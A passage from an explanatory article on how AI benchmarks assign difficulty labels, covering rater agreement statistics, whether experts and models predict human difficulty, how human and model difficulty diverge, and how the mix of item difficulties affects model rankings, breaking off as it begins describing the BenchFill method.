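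These margins also don't account for differences between people. Mozafari and colleagues give the ages and education of the 12 quality raters, but not of the three people who answered the questions. Three other people might find the hard tier much easier, especially if they know more about its subjects.

### Why the order doesn't identify the cause

Missing knowledge, rather than harder reasoning, could also explain the lower accuracy. PARSE questions come without a text that contains the answer, so solvers have to know the facts themselves. If a question combines three facts and someone has an 80% chance of knowing each one, they will know all three only 51% of the time, even if combining them is trivial.

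Errors in the answer key could also contribute. Neither the correctness ratings nor the readability ratings are broken down by tier, and GPT-4o may well have made more mistakes on the questions it generated as hard. Scores on one subtype give some reason for concern about the key. On yes/no questions that compare things and require several facts, Gemma 2 27B, LLaMA 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B all scored between 56% and 58% in each of six prompt settings. On simple yes/no questions that require several facts, they scored between 93% and 97%.

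Random guessing would score about 50% on these comparisons. When three models from different companies get nearly the same low score, whatever the prompt, their answers may differ from the key on the same questions. The key may be wrong, or the models may be making the same mistake. Blind answers from people could help settle this, although the sample of 270 contains only 15 questions of this subtype.

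The order that Mozafari and colleagues found still supports the claim that people fail the hard questions more often, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning, the knowledge required, the wording or the answer key is responsible. Readability scores for each tier would help to check the effect of wording, and a record of which facts each annotator knew would help to check the effect of knowledge.

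### Measuring agreement

The average accuracy of three annotators also doesn't show whether they failed the same questions. If they did, those questions are probably hard. If each failed different ones, the failures may mostly reflect gaps in what each person knows. Mozafari and colleagues don't report agreement between the annotators.

The simplest such figure is the share of items on which two people agree, but people also agree by chance. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark about privacy in AI systems with several users, annotators judged whether particular details were visible or hidden. On one group of questions they agreed 94.3% of the time, but the majority label was "hidden" for only 16.4% of the details. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would both say "visible" about 70% of the time and both say "hidden" about 3% of the time. The exact figure for chance agreement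 is 0.725.

Kappa measures how far people got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.943 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725), or 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance can make a big difference. Over all the visibility questions with a clear majority, the benchmark's own labels matched the human majority 80.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. Labels about whether sharing a detail was appropriate matched 86.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The second kappa is about twice the first, although the raw match rates differ by only about 6 points.

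Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is a poor fit for difficulty tiers. Calling an item "easy" when someone else calls it "hard" is a bigger disagreement than calling it "medium". Weighted kappa takes this into account, most often by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two raters label the same 12 items, and each labels four easy, four medium and four hard. They agree on eight items. The four disagreements could all be between neighbouring tiers, or they could all be between easy and hard.

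| | Neighbouring tiers | Easy against hard |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the same rating | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Plain kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average squared difference | 4 × 1² / 12 = 0.33 | 4 × 2² / 12 = 1.33 |
| Expected by chance | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0 |

In the second case, the raters agree on two-thirds of the items, but weighted kappa is zero because their disagreements are as large overall as those of random ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, and it works with more than two raters and missing ratings.

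### NeuroState-Bench: what did the raters see?

*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) reports extremely high agreement on difficulty ratings, measured by weighted kappa. The benchmark tests whether AI agents keep track of facts and instructions when later information conflicts with them. In one task, the agent has to choose a courier, and only those with a verified badge and relay approval are eligible. A later note makes an ineligible courier look eligible, although the original rule hasn't changed.

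A program generates the 144 tasks in three difficulty tiers. In the harder tiers, it changes settings such as the length of the delay and the number of contradictions and near-misses. Jia then collected 216 human annotations on 104 sampled tasks, about two per task. Annotators rated difficulty from 1 to 5, and Jia divided the average by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2.

| Tier | Mean score | Equivalent rating out of 5 |
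|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.446 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 0.609 | 3.0 |
| Hard | 0.812 | 4.1 |

The ratings rise with the difficulty labels, and weighted kappa is 0.977. The average gap between annotators was 0.0481, the same as if they had differed by one point on five of the 104 tasks and agreed on the other 99. The people who rated demands for Zhou and colleagues agreed less closely before discussion, although they had written the paper together.

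Agreement may be this high because the raters saw the labels. Jia states that every task prompt includes its difficulty band, and the printed examples contain the words "Difficulty band: hard". In a separate check, two annotators sorted tasks by type, and Jia hid the headers that would have revealed the type. Jia describes no such step for the difficulty ratings. If the raters read the full prompts, their average ratings may rise partly because the program's labels influenced them.

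The labels can't fully explain the raters' scores, because the raters also gave higher scores to tasks with a distractor, and every tier contains tasks with and without one. But the prompt describes the distractor too, so two raters who both count visible complications will agree closely, whether or not those complications cause anyone to fail.

These are also ratings rather than pass rates, and the models' results suggest the difference could matter. According to Jia, the clearest example of models doing worse in harder tiers is on tasks about keeping to an early rule, like the courier task. Average success on these tasks fell from 44% in the easy tier to 39% in the hard tier. Each tier has only six such tasks, so the 5-point drop could easily be due to which tasks were included. Repeating the ratings with the difficulty line removed, and having other people solve the tasks, would test the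 labels much better.

### How well experts predict difficulty

Most of the evidence suggests that experts don't predict pass rates accurately enough for builders to rely on their ratings and skip the slower work of collecting answers. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to predict what percentage of students would answer each of 112 true/false exam questions correctly. The questions came from two university courses, one on neural networks and one on machine learning. The professors knew both subjects but had not taught either course.

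| | Neural networks | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The figures are rank correlations with the students' results. By that measure, two professors could not tell which neural-network questions were hard. Professor 3 skipped 16 of those questions as too unfamiliar, which may have improved that professor's figure. In each course, even the most accurate professor's predictions were typically off by about 18 percentage points. On a held-out sample, a program that predicted the same average pass rate for every question was off by 17 points in one course and 13 in the other.

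The professors also had the correct answers in front of them, which probably made traps harder to notice. On some questions, fewer than 40% of students answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, but the professors seldom predicted less than 50%. One practice question for students shows how a trap can work. It states that for any model, the average error on the training data is no greater than the expected error on new data. The answer is "false", because "any model" includes models that happen to do worse on the training data, but "true" is tempting because the statement usually holds for a trained model.

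People who teach the students don't necessarily do much better. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, had 26 sixth-grade teachers predict how their own 724 pupils would do on a 50-item science test. The predictions were not very accurate overall, and were worse for pupils on the borderline of passing. In *Exploring one aspect of pedagogical content knowledge of teaching assistants* (2020), physics teaching assistants overestimated students' scores by 15% on average. Almost all their predictions were between 45% and 65%, so their predictions were furthest off on the hardest questions.

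In *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (2016), non-experts also did poorly when they tried to tell 100 easy quiz questions from 100 hard ones. But the study defined difficulty by prize value on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is itself a label and may not match how often people fail.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. For *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, in the early 1980s, Bejar trained four professional test developers to predict how hard questions about written English would be for students. The developers had 3 to 20 years' experience and spent 21 hours in training, where they discussed questions and saw how students had done. In the final session, the reliability of their ratings was 0.95 on one set of 50 questions and 0.91 on another.

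Their accuracy was much lower. Bejar wanted their estimates to have a correlation approaching 0.80 with the real difficulties, and concluded that the experts were not close to that. The target was roughly the correlation between the same questions' difficulties when measured on two occasions. The experts had probably agreed so well partly because they all used the same table of average difficulties for each type of grammatical error. They also tried to work out what made questions hard, but said they had failed.

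Agreement among raters is therefore weak support for a difficulty label. *Analysis of Learner Independent Variables for Estimating Assessment Items Difficulty Level* (2022) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between experts' judgements of difficulty in three courses, which shows that the experts shared an idea of what a hard question looks like. In the study by Zotos and colleagues, the professors agreed with each other more than with the students' results.

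Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because raters who contradict each other can't all be right. A weighted kappa of 0.2 means that the instructions are unclear or the raters are guessing. A kappa of 0.9 rules out both problems, but the raters could still share a misconception.

### Do comparisons work better?

Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) argue in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* that experts have estimated difficulty poorly because they had to rate each question separately. Judges were reasonably successful when they instead ranked sets of seven mathematics questions by difficulty, using questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

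Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, is less optimistic. He compared experts' paired judgements of difficulty with real results on six mathematics papers from the GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds in England. More than 5,000 candidates took each paper. The correlations between perceived difficulty and the average share of marks that candidates earned ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value. That range includes the correlation of 0.46 that Huang and colleagues found between task authors' ratings and AI agents' failures.

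For comparison, Benton drew small random groups of candidates and used their marks to estimate the difficulty of each question. One candidate's marks usually gave about as good an estimate as the whole panel of experts, and marks from five candidates almost always gave a better one.

Correlations can also be misleading when the tests differ. Adding a few questions like 3 + 4 to a GCSE paper would raise the correlation, because any expert can see that they are easier than the rest, even though the experts would be no better at ranking the original questions. Benton therefore also calculated how far a prediction based on experts' judgements would typically be from the real result. The table shows this for some of the tests in the article.

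| Test | Size of correlation | Spread of real results (points) | Typical error of prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School admission, arithmetic | 0.84 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.79 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| GCSE mathematics, Unit 1 Foundation | 0.57 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| GCSE mathematics, Unit 2 Higher | 0.26 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Road haulage qualification | 0.18 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The spread is roughly the error that someone would make by predicting the average for every question. On the road haulage test, the experts did no better than this. The typical error was still smaller than for the SAT questions, where the correlation was 0.79, because the road haulage questions varied less in difficulty.

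Averaging experts' judgements over many questions still leaves considerable error. Benton split one GCSE paper into random halves 100 times and used the experts' judgements to predict which half was harder. The prediction was wrong 28 times, although this was one of the papers on which the experts had done best.

For benchmarks, this suggests that experts can separate very different questions, such as a school exercise and a research problem, but are much less reliable at separating medium questions from hard ones within the same kind of material. Where ordinary participants can attempt the questions, asking five of them to answer is likely to be more useful than asking a panel which questions look hard, but only if the five resemble the group the label is about and make a serious attempt.

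### A stronger check

Suppose a builder claims that a benchmark's hard tier needs deeper reasoning and is also harder for people. A good check would begin by having at least three people answer each of about 300 items per tier without seeing the labels. The builder removes every trace of the label, including headers and file names, and shuffles the items from all tiers together. With three tiers and three people per item, that makes 2,700 answers, which take 90 hours at two minutes each. That is feasible for many projects, since building and validating CrossCheck-Bench took more than 450 hours of human work.

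Researchers must record participants' ability to show whom the items are hard for. Education and first language are useful measures, but a short set of questions that every participant answers is better because it allows comparison with later groups. It is also better to have many participants answer a few items each than to have three people answer all of them.

Some items should test the participants. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes a check of image labels in which one volunteer judged 450 items. Twenty repeated earlier items at least 50 places later, to measure consistency. Another 30 had labels that earlier reviews had settled as right or wrong. The volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If someone with these error rates judges 20% of labels wrong, the corrected estimate is 0.20 / (1 − 0.29), or about 28%. This correction is rough because only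 15 of the known labels were wrong.

People who did not help build the benchmark should rate the language and the reasoning on separate scales, without seeing the tier or the answer key. Those who helped build it may remember which items they meant to be hard. For reasoning, asking raters to write down the steps and mark which ones depend on earlier ones is safer than asking for an overall impression. The builder can then publish the average rating on each scale for each tier, along with a weighted kappa.

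Showing people the labels at the end can still be useful, because they may notice something they missed. *RITE* (2026) used a two-stage procedure to check automatic judgements about AI shopping agents. Participants first gave their own answers, which the software locked. They then saw the automatic labels and the reasons for them, and said whether they agreed. *RITE* treats the locked answers as the main evidence. The same procedure would suit difficulty labels, because it would record when a rater changes "easy" to "hard" after seeing the label.

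To test whether wording explains the gap between tiers, the builder also rewrites 100 items from each tier in plain language and gives each participant one version at random. Rewriting only the hard items would leave no way to tell whether plain language helps that tier more than the others. Here are invented results with 300 answers for each version in each tier:

| Tier | Original wording | Plain wording |
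|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 91% |
| Medium | 81% | 85% |
| Hard | 64% | 77% |

The gap between easy and hard questions falls from 26 points to 14, so the original wording accounts for about 12 points, give or take 8. The remaining 14 points could come from reasoning, knowledge or faulty answer keys. Reviewing the written steps and the answer keys can narrow down the causes.

The builder should decide what to do with surprising items before seeing any results. A reasonable set of rules would be:

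- If nearly everyone fails an item, or most people give the same "wrong" answer, review the key before changing the label.
- If plain wording makes an item much easier, and the wording isn't part of what the test measures, use the plain version and collect new answers.
- If the label is about reasoning depth, change it only when the analysis of the steps was wrong. People may find a deep item easy, as they might with the deep, plain marble question.
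- If the label is about human pass rates, change it only when the item's pass rate is outside the tier's range by more than the margin of error.

Three answers are far too few for the last rule. If half of people can solve an item, there is a one in eight chance that all three participants get it right. Even with 30 participants, the margin of error for a single item is about 18 percentage points, so it makes sense to collect extra answers only for items that look out of place.

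Finally, new people should answer the relabeled items to check whether the new order is real. If a builder moves every "hard" item that three people happened to solve into the easy tier, the tiers will look better ordered on those same answers even if the labels are unrelated to difficulty.

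## Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Even if new participants also do worst on the items labeled hard in a benchmark, AI models may not. Likewise, labels based on models' failures may be a poor guide to which items people find hard.

Questions that people find easy can be very hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual questions, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, though newer models may do better.

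*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people and models had nearly opposite strengths. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and best on questions about images (84%). Eighteen models averaged 98% on the mathematics and 83% on the images. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Of these, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models.

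Faulty answer keys don't explain this, because a reviewer confirmed that 244 of the 248 human answers marked wrong were the person's mistake. The 18 models answered only questions that at least three of four people had solved, but five models that answered all 315 candidate questions had the same order of strengths.

### Models' failures and human labels

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, first posted in November 2025, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues estimated how difficult each question in six datasets was for models. They applied the Rasch model to right and wrong answers from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They then compared these estimates with measures of difficulty that people commonly use, where the datasets had them: school grade, expert ratings, question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps.

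Most of the correlations were weak. These are some of the strongest and weakest:

| Measure | Dataset | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | −0.28 |

The GSM8K result gives some support to counting steps as a measure of difficulty in simple arithmetic problems. The MATH result is weaker evidence against step counts than it looks, because the leaderboard used only the 1,324 test problems at MATH's hardest level. A narrow range of difficulty weakens a correlation, so the correlation might be stronger across all five levels.

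The leaderboard is also old, and its thousands of entries probably include many variants of the same few models. Kordi and colleagues checked their estimates on Qwen3 models, which were not on the leaderboard, and accuracy fell as estimated difficulty rose. That suggests the estimates work for somewhat newer models, but Qwen3 dates from 2025 and is well behind the best current models.

*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The AoPS scale places these problems at levels 7, 8 and 9. The levels had a correlation of 0.80 with contestants' scores, so they describe difficulty for people well. But for six language models, accuracy was about the same at all three levels, and the length of their solutions was almost unrelated to the level.

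The narrow range of levels can't be the whole explanation, because contestants' scores varied strongly across the same range. But the two groups were graded differently. Putnam contestants earn marks for written proofs, while Helzerman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each model had reached the right answer. Its verdicts match those of human graders 86% of the time. The six models were also small or old, and none was a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for current models.

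Human difficulty labels sometimes predict models' results. The ratings that authors gave their own terminal tasks predicted AI agents' failures moderately well. Helzerman and colleagues found that models did worse at higher difficulty levels on two wider sets of competition problems, although a model's success or failure explained only 13% of the variation in level on one set and 5% on the other.

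### Models' failures and students' results

Comparing models with students' actual results avoids relying on labels. Li, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) for four exams: the USMLE (the American medical licensing exam), a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT. They had 21 models answer the questions and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them.

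| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for students | Questions that over 90% of models solved | Same, among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Nearly all the models solved most of the USMLE questions, whether or not medical students found them hard. This ceiling effect partly explains the low correlation. Noise in the students' results is a less likely explanation, since more than 300 students answered each question.

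Where students and models disagreed, it was mostly on questions that students found hard and models got right. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, most models failed no more than 1.3% in any exam. *An Exam for Active Observers* shows the opposite for its visual questions, which people found easy and models often failed. How people and models differ therefore depends heavily on the type of task.

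Other studies have found anything from no agreement to strong agreement:

- In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and models tried to understand deliberately confusing computer code. Reasoning models' results had a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.30 with people's, while the other models' results had no significant correlation with them.
- *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found a correlation of 0.38 on videos of moving objects. The models also shared more errors with each other than with people.
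- *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the pass rates of AI models and students on a small programming exam. Even there, the models did much better than students on some of the harder problems.

In the video study, people averaged 30.7% on the videos that fewer than half of them judged correctly, while a model called V-JEPA2 averaged 50.4%. This comparison can mislead, because the model's score was close to what guessing would give. Guessing beats people on any set of two-choice questions selected because most people got them wrong.

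### Asking a model what people will find hard

A model that solves a question easily might still predict that students will fail it. If so, builders could get human difficulty labels without testing anyone. Li and colleagues gave the same 21 models each exam question with its correct answer and asked how difficult the question was. The table shows rank correlations between the models' estimates and students' results.

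| Model | USMLE | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

GPT-5 solved problems better than GPT-4.1 but predicted their difficulty less well. Like the professors in the study by Zotos and colleagues, the models also agreed with each other more than with the students. The models' predictions were still a better guide to what students find hard than the models' own errors, at least on average across the stronger models.

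Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several such roles helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful role-play.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admissions test as easy, medium or hard. This is how three models labelled the 65 questions that were hard for students:

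| Model | Labelled easy | Labelled medium | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (with random variation turned off) | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The newer models put questions in a better order than these labels suggest. At default settings, the rank correlation with the true levels was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.48 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Much of their error therefore comes from rating questions as easier than they are, which a builder with some student results could correct by moving the boundaries between tiers. Wang and colleagues got the best agreement from ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained on questions with known difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also cites a study in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian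 national exam.

The best recent result on medical questions is somewhat higher. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.44 between Claude Opus 5's ratings and difficulty on 201 USMLE questions, and 0.49 on 158 questions from an exam for physician assistants. With so few questions, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way. Combining open-weight models' pairwise comparisons with the models' own answers and simple features of the questions worked about as well. An exam board can run such models on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send secret questions to an outside company.

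Labels from a model that also writes the questions may be worse. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model wrote questions for data science courses and labelled them easy, medium or hard. Across 311 questions and 7,888 student responses, the correlation between the labels and difficulty for students was 0.06. With about 25 responses per question, chance could have weakened the correlation but is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. The labels followed the question's format and the type of thinking the model had said the question required.

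### Simple questions that students get wrong

Models are especially likely to underestimate a question's difficulty when students share a misconception about it. In *The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026), 770 Indonesian undergraduates answered 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions without a calculator. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot each rated the difficulty of every question five times on a scale from 1 to 100.

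The ratings put the questions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70. But they were much too low for several questions about fractions:

| Question | Average difficulty rating | Students correct | A common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 12 | 34% | 50 |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 13 | 38% | 19 |
| 2⅗ + 1⅔ | 17 | 43% | 3⅝ |
| ⅔ − ⅗ | 15 | 45% | ½ |

The answer to 100 ÷ ½ is 200, because there are 200 halves in 100. Students who answered 50 had divided by two, perhaps because they believed division always makes a number smaller. The question had four options, so students overall did only 9 percentage points better than guessing.

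This question takes one step and has no difficult words, so neither reasoning depth nor wording explains why so many students failed it. La Hadi and colleagues think the models rate a question by when schools teach the topic, and fractions are taught early. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the models may instead have given low ratings because the calculations are short. The table also shows some of the worst cases out of only 32 questions, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

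*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared image-and-text models with children on six kinds of task. Compared with the models, the children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions.

### Human difficulty inside the model

Models may contain more information about how hard people find a question than the ratings they give show. Before a language model writes an answer, it turns the question into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts, for example, how hard the question is.

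In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. The best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with how difficult people found competition mathematics problems. On GSM8K, where the difficulty values come from other models' answers, the best correlation was 0.58. But the two datasets contain different questions, so the gap could have come from the datasets rather than from a difference between human and model difficulty.

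Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed this issue by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same competition problems. They also tried to predict difficulty from the words of each problem alone. GPT-OSS-20B appears three times in the table because it can run with low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| What the method predicts | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
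|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, from words alone | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The model's own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own success rate, from words alone | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Difficulty for students was easier to predict than difficulty for models in every case. Part of the reason may be that GPT-OSS-20B made five attempts at each problem, which gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. But Qwen2.5-Math made 50 attempts and the gap was still large.

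The words alone gave a correlation of more than 0.7, so the probes' 0.87 is less impressive than it seems. The words probably reveal the topic and the level of the contest, which predict much of how students will do. The activations added useful information beyond the words.

These results are compatible with the weak agreement between people's and models' failures. A model's activations can contain information about what students find hard even if the model fails on different questions, just as a teacher can predict pupils' mistakes without making them. A probe is also trained on hundreds of questions with known difficulty. A model that rates difficulty without examples lacks this information, which may be why its ratings are worse.

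Models also tend to reason at greater length on problems that people find harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that were harder for students, including ones it could solve reliably. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that models' reasoning was longer on questions that took people longer to answer, after adjusting for question length.

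As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the correlation between difficulty for students and the probe's estimate of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. This is probably because the model solved more of the problems that students find hard.

### Which kind of difficulty to use

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures are poorly suited to studying language models, and that researchers should estimate difficulty from models' own answers. The evidence supports them when the goal is to predict which questions a model will fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. They used such predictions to choose which of several models should answer each MATH problem, and matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Difficulty estimated from models'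 answers can also predict the expense of running them. In the benchmark *GIM* (2026), the amount of text that models processed and wrote rose roughly exponentially with this kind of difficulty.

The main argument for human difficulty labels is that people understand them, which is why Wei and colleagues labelled CMATH by school grade. Most readers can't interpret a difficulty of 1.2 calculated from the models on an old leaderboard. Human difficulty also doesn't change when a new model comes out. Lugoloobi and Russell found that, as they trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, probes for human difficulty improved while probes for GSM8K's model-based difficulty got worse, which they take as a sign that human labels are more stable. Stability doesn't make the labels good predictors of model failure, though, and Lugoloobi's later paper warns that human labels may increasingly misrepresent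 what models find hard.

The label "hard for people" indicates how many people could do a task, but a model's success on that task is weak evidence that it can do tasks people find easier. Someone who can solve an olympiad problem can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, while a model that solves the same problem may not be able to.

The best choice depends on what the label is for:

| Purpose | Difficulty to use | Reason |
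|---|---|---|
| Choosing informative questions for a short test of models | For models of similar ability | Questions that they all pass or all fail give little information |
| Choosing which model should answer a question | For each model in question | Models fail different questions |
| Comparing a model's results with those of pupils or professionals | For that group of people | The comparison is about what those people can do |
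| Writing an exam for students | For similar students | Models miss shared misconceptions |
| Finding out whether deeper reasoning causes failures | Neither alone | Pass rates don't identify the cause |

A benchmark can label difficulty for people and for models separately, and the questions where the two labels disagree most are worth checking by hand. If people find a question easy and nearly every model fails it, the models may have a real weakness or the grading may be faulty. When nearly every model solves a question that people find hard, the models may have the necessary knowledge, or they may have seen the answer in training.

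## How difficulty labels affect what scores mean

Most benchmarks report one number, the share of items a model gets right. That number is an average of the model's accuracy on easy and hard items, weighted by how many of each the benchmark contains. The weighting can decide which of two models comes first:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy items | 95% | 88% |
| Accuracy on hard items | 40% | 55% |
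| Score if 80% of items are easy | 84% | 81.4% |
| Score if 50% of items are easy | 67.5% | 71.5% |

Model A scores 7 points higher than Model B on easy items and 15 points lower on hard ones, so it leads overall whenever more than about 68% of the items are easy. This is why A leads by 2.6 points on the mostly easy benchmark and trails by 4 on the evenly split one. Neither mix is wrong in itself, and someone who needs a model for routine questions should prefer A.

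When two models are compared, items that both solve don't change which one ranks higher, but they shrink the gap between their scores. In IndiaFinBench, more than a third of the items didn't distinguish between any of the twelve models.

### A benchmark as a spread of difficulties

Real benchmarks have more than two levels of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* describes a benchmark as a distribution of items along a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The evaluator may have a different distribution in mind, such as the mix of tasks that users will bring. The researchers measure the difference between the two using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

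This distance limits how misleading a comparison between two models can be:

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the intended mix| ≤ L × distance

L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty scale. With easy items at 0 and hard ones at 1, model A's lead over model B falls from 7 points at 0 to −15 at 1, so L is 22 if the lead changes steadily. Turning the mostly easy benchmark into an even split means moving 30% of the items from 0 to 1, so the distance between the two mixes is 0.3. The lead can therefore differ by at most 22 × 0.3 = 6.6 points between them. It differs by that full amount here, going from A ahead by 2.6 to B ahead by 4. If B had led by more than 6.6 points under the even split, B would have led on the mostly easy benchmark too.

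L is hard to estimate because doing so takes many items at every level of difficulty. The bound also assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on how difficult an item is. Suppose two sets of items are equally hard, the first because of long chains of reasoning and the second because of tangled grammar. Replacing the first set with the second leaves the difficulty unchanged, so the formula predicts no change in score, but a model that copes well with tangled grammar would score higher on the second set.

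The researchers place items on the scale using the Rasch model, which assumes that the more able of two AI models has the better chance on every item. If that were exactly true, changing the mix of items could not reverse the order of two models, so reversals like the one between A and B can happen only where the Rasch model is wrong. The researchers also tried statistical models with two or three separate abilities, but most of those fits were unstable.

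### What 25 benchmarks look like

The researchers estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. Twelve open-weight models attempted every item in 21 of these benchmarks between 4 and 32 times. For the other four, which test agents, the researchers used published results.

With no intended mix to compare against, they used a uniform one, in which every stretch of the scale has the same share of items. They prove that this is the safest choice for someone who has no idea where on the scale two models differ. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from uniform. Here are some of the results:

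| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |

A large distance is acceptable if the builder wanted that mix of difficulties. The distance also depends on the scale, which runs from 0 for each benchmark's easiest item to 1 for its hardest, so a single extremely hard item pushes all the others towards 0.

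The last column matters most to people who use a benchmark to track a model's training. If a model learns to solve problems of a difficulty that no item has, its score may not change. The researchers prove that when an improvement covers a range of difficulties no wider than the largest gap between items, no number of repeated attempts will reveal it in the worst case, where the improvement falls entirely inside the gap. Enough attempts will reveal an improvement over a wider range. Real training probably also helps a little with the items on either side of the gap.

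Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. In small benchmarks, chance alone could produce some of these gaps. If the 30 items in AIME 2026 were scattered at random, the largest gap would be roughly 0.13 on average, so its actual gap is unremarkable. Chance doesn't explain the gap in HumanEval, where 164 randomly scattered items would leave a largest gap of only about 0.03.

### Writing items to fill the gaps

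The same researchers built BenchFill, a method for adding items in the gaps. It aims for the middle of a gap and works in rounds:

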